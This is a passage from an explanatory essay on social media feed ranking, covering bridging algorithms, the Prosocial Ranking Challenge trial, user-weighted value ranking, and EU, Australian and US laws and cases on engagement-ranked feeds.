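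The rule was applied to 857,256 past notes and published 75.4 per cent of those that X had published, plus 35,945 others. Randomly sampled raters judged the additions about as good as the notes that only X's method had published. Where both methods published a note, the new rule was typically 0.9 hours faster, a modest gain against a delay of 26 hours. The rule is guided by X's past decisions, so it would repeat their mistakes, and accounts posing as both sides could satisfy it too.

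Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both sides can share a false belief. A correct note about a bitterly disputed subject may also never win over enough people on one side. For ordinary posts, a platform may care more about tone than truth, and the evidence on tone is encouraging. In 2020 Facebook found that comments that drew engagement from people with different politics tended to be more respectful, and that bullying drew less of this engagement.

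### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A feed can't wait for a hundred ratings of every post, so anyone who wants to rank posts by bridging has to predict it. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested several ways of doing so in the largest independent trial of alternative rankings so far. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what 9,386 American users saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the normal feeds or to one of five rankers. Three of these came from a competition, and the organisers chose the other two:

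| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which, say, a liberal takes a conservative position | Not significant |
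| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 SD |

Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This was partly because people felt cooler towards their own side, which not everyone would consider an improvement. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side and support for political violence didn't detectably change.

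I would treat the polarisation result as promising but not secure. It was significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the researchers had ten main outcomes, so one could quite easily have passed by luck. In its favour, all five estimates were in the same direction, and the effect was close in size to what Piccardi and colleagues found on X. The differences between rankers are less certain. Only one of the two bridging rankers that reordered existing posts had a significant effect, but this doesn't establish that it worked better than the other.

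Daily use changed little, falling by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit and rising by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's own ranking had already held people's attention as well as possible, changing it should have lowered use. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can't assume that every social improvement will reduce its business. Diverse Approval was the exception, significantly reducing time on X.

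Users' recent experiences on social media also worsened slightly, by 0.038 SD on an index, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both put unfamiliar accounts into the feed, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed political posts that people may have wanted. News can be depressing as well. The ranker that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without a significant drop in reported experience, which makes it the best candidate of the five.

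The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although dropouts were spread evenly across the groups.

More importantly, like other trials on individual users, this one couldn't test how creators would respond. Stray and colleagues expect bigger benefits if a whole platform made the change, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to be more constructive. But those politicians and journalists might just learn to sound constructive. The researchers included a measure of "nuance" at first, but dropped it because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had ranked posts by that measure, people could have gained reach by padding them.

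### Letting users choose their values

In all of these methods, the platform or its researchers decide what to promote. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* gives that choice to users. It uses the same list of 19 basic values as the audit by Epstein and colleagues. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (less of this) to 1 (more of this), and the software multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

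This is again a weighted sum. If a user sets the weight for caring to 1 and the weight for power to −0.5, a post that scores 5 for caring and 4 for power gets 3 points. It ranks above a post that scores 2 for caring and 0 for power, even though the user wanted to see less about power.

In the first of two experiments, 141 American users of X saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They correctly identified which was which 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the second, 250 people used sliders to set the weights themselves. They recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time if they had moved one slider, but 61.5 per cent if they had moved more than one. Combinations of values are evidently hard to see in twenty posts, even for the person who chose them.

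Among the 47 people who were free to move all 19 sliders, the settings mostly matched the values they had reported in a questionnaire. Their new feeds gained more posts about other people's welfare than about success, wealth or status. But each person used the system only once, and someone who picks "caring" in an experiment may not want that feed for long. The researchers also asked only whether people could recognise the feed, not whether they preferred it.

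Most people might never touch the sliders. Platforms at the workshop reported that, apart from following accounts, at most a few per cent of users change any setting that affects ranking, though one platform had raised participation as much as tenfold by making its controls more prominent. If few people change the settings, the platform still chooses the values that shape what nearly everyone sees, because it sets the default weights.

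Personal weights make the ranking harder to game in one way, because no single formula applies to everyone. But the language model rates a post only on its content, including its images and links, and not on who wrote it. A company selling dubious supplements could fill its posts with caring language and reach the people who had asked to see more of it.

The other danger is that people will see only posts that reflect their own values. Users of X already tend to follow accounts that share their values, and sliders would let them remove many of the remaining posts that express other values. This may affect polarisation less than expected, since Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in attitudes when Facebook showed people less from like-minded sources. It could still leave people with little idea of what others care about. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests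 limiting how far anyone can move a value from its usual range among all users, or adding posts that express opposing values but appeal widely. Neither idea has been tested, and both would sometimes show people posts they had asked not to see.

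## Laws that restrict engagement-ranked feeds

Platforms could already rank by surveys, quality ratings or agreement, but a company that expects a change to reduce engagement has little reason to make it. Lawmakers and courts have several ways to push, and most of them leave the ranking objective in place:

| Approach | Example | What the company must do | Can it still rank by predicted engagement? |
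|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | EU, Article 27 | Explain its main ranking criteria | Yes |
| Risk assessment | EU, Articles 34 and 35 | Find and reduce serious risks | Yes, if its safeguards work |
| Feed without profiling | EU, Article 38 | Offer one | Yes, in its other feeds |
| Choice of default | Australia | Let users open the app on accounts they follow | Yes, for users who choose recommendations |
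| Parental consent | California, New York | Get consent before personalising a minor's feed | Yes, for adults |
| Liability for design | US negligence cases | Pay for harm its design causes | Yes, at the risk of damages |

### Duties under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, contains the first three. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommendations, why they matter, and how users can change them. A platform can apparently comply by naming predicted comments as an important criterion without giving their weight. X published much more than this in August 2026.

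Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess how their recommender systems contribute to risks such as election manipulation and harm to mental health, and then reduce those risks. The law largely lets each platform choose how to reduce them.

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment gave weak evidence that its main safeguard against repetitive feeds works. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that TikTok accepted that repeated videos on one theme can harm people even if every video follows its rules. The safeguard, "dispersion", breaks up runs of similar videos. But TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium based partly on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals can't show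 whether it works.

Article 38 requires the same very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. That version can still rank by popularity. When the duty took effect in 2023, TikTok's version showed videos that were popular locally and around the world. Such a feed still ranks by engagement, but it uses the combined engagement of all users instead of one user's. In the CoSimRec simulations, coordinated accounts could manipulate a popularity ranking on all three datasets.

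Letting users choose a feed also has little effect if the app doesn't save their choice. In October 2025 a district court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app.

### The European Commission's cases against TikTok

The Commission, which enforces these rules against the largest platforms, has several cases against TikTok:

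| Subject | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| Romanian presidential election | Investigation open since December 2024, no findings |
| Addictive design | Preliminary finding of a breach, 6 February 2026 |
| Protection of minors | Preliminary finding of a breach, July 2026 |
| "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding of a breach, 6 November 2026 |

A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can contest. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its global annual turnover.

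The Romanian case concerns whether TikTok did enough to limit election manipulation, not whether the campaign for Georgescu changed the result. On 8 October 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that officials were still asking TikTok for a lot of evidence and could also draw on other European elections, DailyBusiness.ro reported. Hodea (2026), in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*, stressed that an open investigation does not mean TikTok is guilty.

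The February finding covered the recommender and features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The Commission thought constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them on "autopilot", a state close to that of the impulsive self in the two-selves model. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

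Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials described the November finding, which concerns the ranking itself, as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The officials analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, choosing videos that were legal and followed TikTok's rules. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

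The Commission's officials did not need the exact algorithm for these tests, which suggests that regulators can judge a feed by what it recommends. They kept their testing methods secret because a company that knew them could improve its test results without helping anyone else, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

Comparing users who have a safeguard with users who don't would give better evidence, but it means withholding the safeguard from some people. TikTok ran such a comparison on changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, leaving about 10 per cent of users without them. Martin reports that this group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022, and that US senators demanded answers from the company in August 2026.

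### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The government had announced its plan for feeds on 8 September in *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026). Platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed shows personalised recommendations or the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16, since Australia already has a minimum age for social media.

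The government's announcement doesn't mention chronological order, though some coverage called this a switch to chronological defaults. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the choice decides which accounts supply the posts, not how the platform orders them. Unless later rules forbid it, a platform could offer a feed of followed accounts and rank it by predicted replies.

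Much of the Act's effect will depend on rules set by the communications minister, who can specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls should work. Her department has been consulting on the details. She announced that the wider duty of care would have a 12-month transition, ending in late November 2027.

The announcement also doesn't explain what happens to someone who ignores the notification. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred feeds without algorithmic recommendations unless users asked for them. The choice of default matters, since far more people in Meta's test of hidden like counts used the setting when it was the default.

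The rest of the Act covers design more broadly. Companies must assess risks in writing every year and identify major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and users can sue. The opposition argued that penalties this large could lead platforms to restrict lawful speech. That worry is reasonable for the duty to prevent harm, but less so for the choice of feed, which doesn't require anyone to remove a post.

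### Why frequent posting games a chronological feed

Even a law that required chronological order would leave one signal to manipulate. A chronological feed ranks posts by age, so an author can always get a newer post to the top by posting again.

Suppose a user follows 100 accounts and reads the 20 newest posts once a day. Ninety-nine of the accounts post once a day, and the other, a shop, posts 33 times at even intervals. The shop wrote 33 of the day's 132 posts, so it gets about five of the 20 places. If it doubles its output, it gets about eight. It could get the same number of places with fewer posts if it knew when the user opened the app. A friend who posted once that morning may not appear at all.

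Other accounts can respond in kind. In a standard economic model of contests, *N* accounts compete for a reader's attention, and each gets a share equal to its share of the posts. If *c* is the cost of a post as a fraction of what the reader's whole attention is worth, each account posts:

posts per account = (N − 1) / (N² × c)

With 100 accounts and c = 0.01, each account posts about once a day. If AI tools halve the cost, each posts about twice a day and still gets 1 per cent of the reader's attention. The reader has twice as many posts to choose from and sees a smaller proportion of them.

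Chronological order still removes some ways to cheat. Fake likes don't move a post up, and neither do the replies that an insult attracts, though such posts can still spread if followed accounts can repost them. Users can also unfollow an account that floods their feed. A platform could limit flooding by showing only each account's latest post until the user asks for more, but the feed would then no longer be purely chronological. X's ranked feed already does something similar by lowering the scores of repeated posts by the same author.

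Facebook and Instagram users who got a chronological feed in 2020 saw more untrustworthy content and did not become measurably less polarised, so the experiments don't show that chronological order is generally healthier. A feed of followed accounts also keeps some effects of earlier ranking, which would limit how much Australia's choice can help existing users.

### Who wants a chronological feed

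In a 2026 poll, 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 44 per cent preferred algorithmic feeds and 38 per cent preferred chronological ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*.

Platforms can argue that heavy users know the product best. Critics can reply that heavy users are the most likely to have a habit they regret. The poll can't settle this, because people who like algorithmic feeds presumably spend more time on them, whether or not that time does them good.

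By these numbers, a chronological default would suit more people. Weighting preferences by time spent on social media would change this only in an extreme case. If heavy users are between a tenth and a fifth of the public, they would have to account for roughly four-fifths of all time spent before algorithmic feeds came out ahead. But neither option has a majority, so any default would be wrong for many people, and an easy and lasting way to change it matters as much as the default.

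Poll respondents are also stating a preference about a label. When Milli and colleagues had Twitter users judge actual tweets, the users slightly preferred those from the ranked feed, except for political tweets. Platforms make a similar argument, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*. They say people claim to prefer feeds without algorithms but engage less when they get them. Hutchinson asks whether less engagement would be bad. It wouldn't be if the time people cut was time they regretted spending, but in the earlier company tests, people with chronological feeds also came back less often.

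### US state laws and the free-speech objection

California and New York both passed laws in 2024 that require a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor an "addictive feed". Both laws define this roughly as a feed that selects or orders posts using information about the user or the user's device. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow. The definitions depend on the use of personal data rather than the ranking objective, so a platform might lawfully rank those posts by their total likes.

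NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law as a restriction on speech. It argues that arranging posts is an editorial choice, like a newspaper's, and that minors have a right to see lawful material. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let the limits on feeds stand and blocked a separate rule about like counts. It left the limits in place because NetChoice had challenged every application of them at once and had not shown that they were invalid so broadly. The court did not hold that feeds have no protection as speech.

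In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court supported part of the industry's argument by treating a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as expression. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond solely to how users behave online. A feed that ranks only by predicted engagement may therefore have the weakest claim to First Amendment protection, while one that promotes civility or accuracy has a stronger claim. Real feeds combine engagement ranking with content standards. X, for example, adds up predicted user actions but also filters out spam and gore.

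Platforms have a second defence in Section 230, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating them as the publisher of what users post. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether this covers recommendations. One held in 2024 that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own speech, while another held in 2025 that the law did protect Facebook's recommendations. A platform that argues its feed is its own expression can therefore weaken its Section 230 defence when it is sued over what the feed recommends.

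Lawyers suing the platforms have tried to avoid this dispute by focusing on design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Her lawyers blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications rather than particular posts. Meta argued that her difficulties had other causes. The jury considered the features together, so its verdict doesn't measure how much harm the ranking did by itself. The verdict also doesn't specify what either company should rank by. Still, the threat of many similar claims could make a company test a feature's long-term effects before adding it.

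### Rules about the ranking signals

The Commission has gone furthest towards regulating what feeds optimise for. In the November case, it wants TikTok to rely on explicit signals of what people want instead of inferring it from behaviour such as viewing time. Its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the DSA give similar advice. Explicit signals would help someone who keeps watching sad videos without wanting more of them, but they would help less if a teenager with an eating disorder asked for diet videos.

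Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that meaningful change requires binding rules rather than quick fixes. In September 2026, the European Commission proposed such a rule in its KIDS Act. It would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that the proposal still needs support from the European Parliament and member states.

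The word "solely" could leave a loophole. A platform could keep its engagement formula, add predicted survey answers with a weight too small to change the order of most posts, and no longer be relying solely on engagement. To prevent this, the law would have to set a minimum influence for the other signals, or regulators would have to test what children's feeds recommend, as the Commission did with TikTok.
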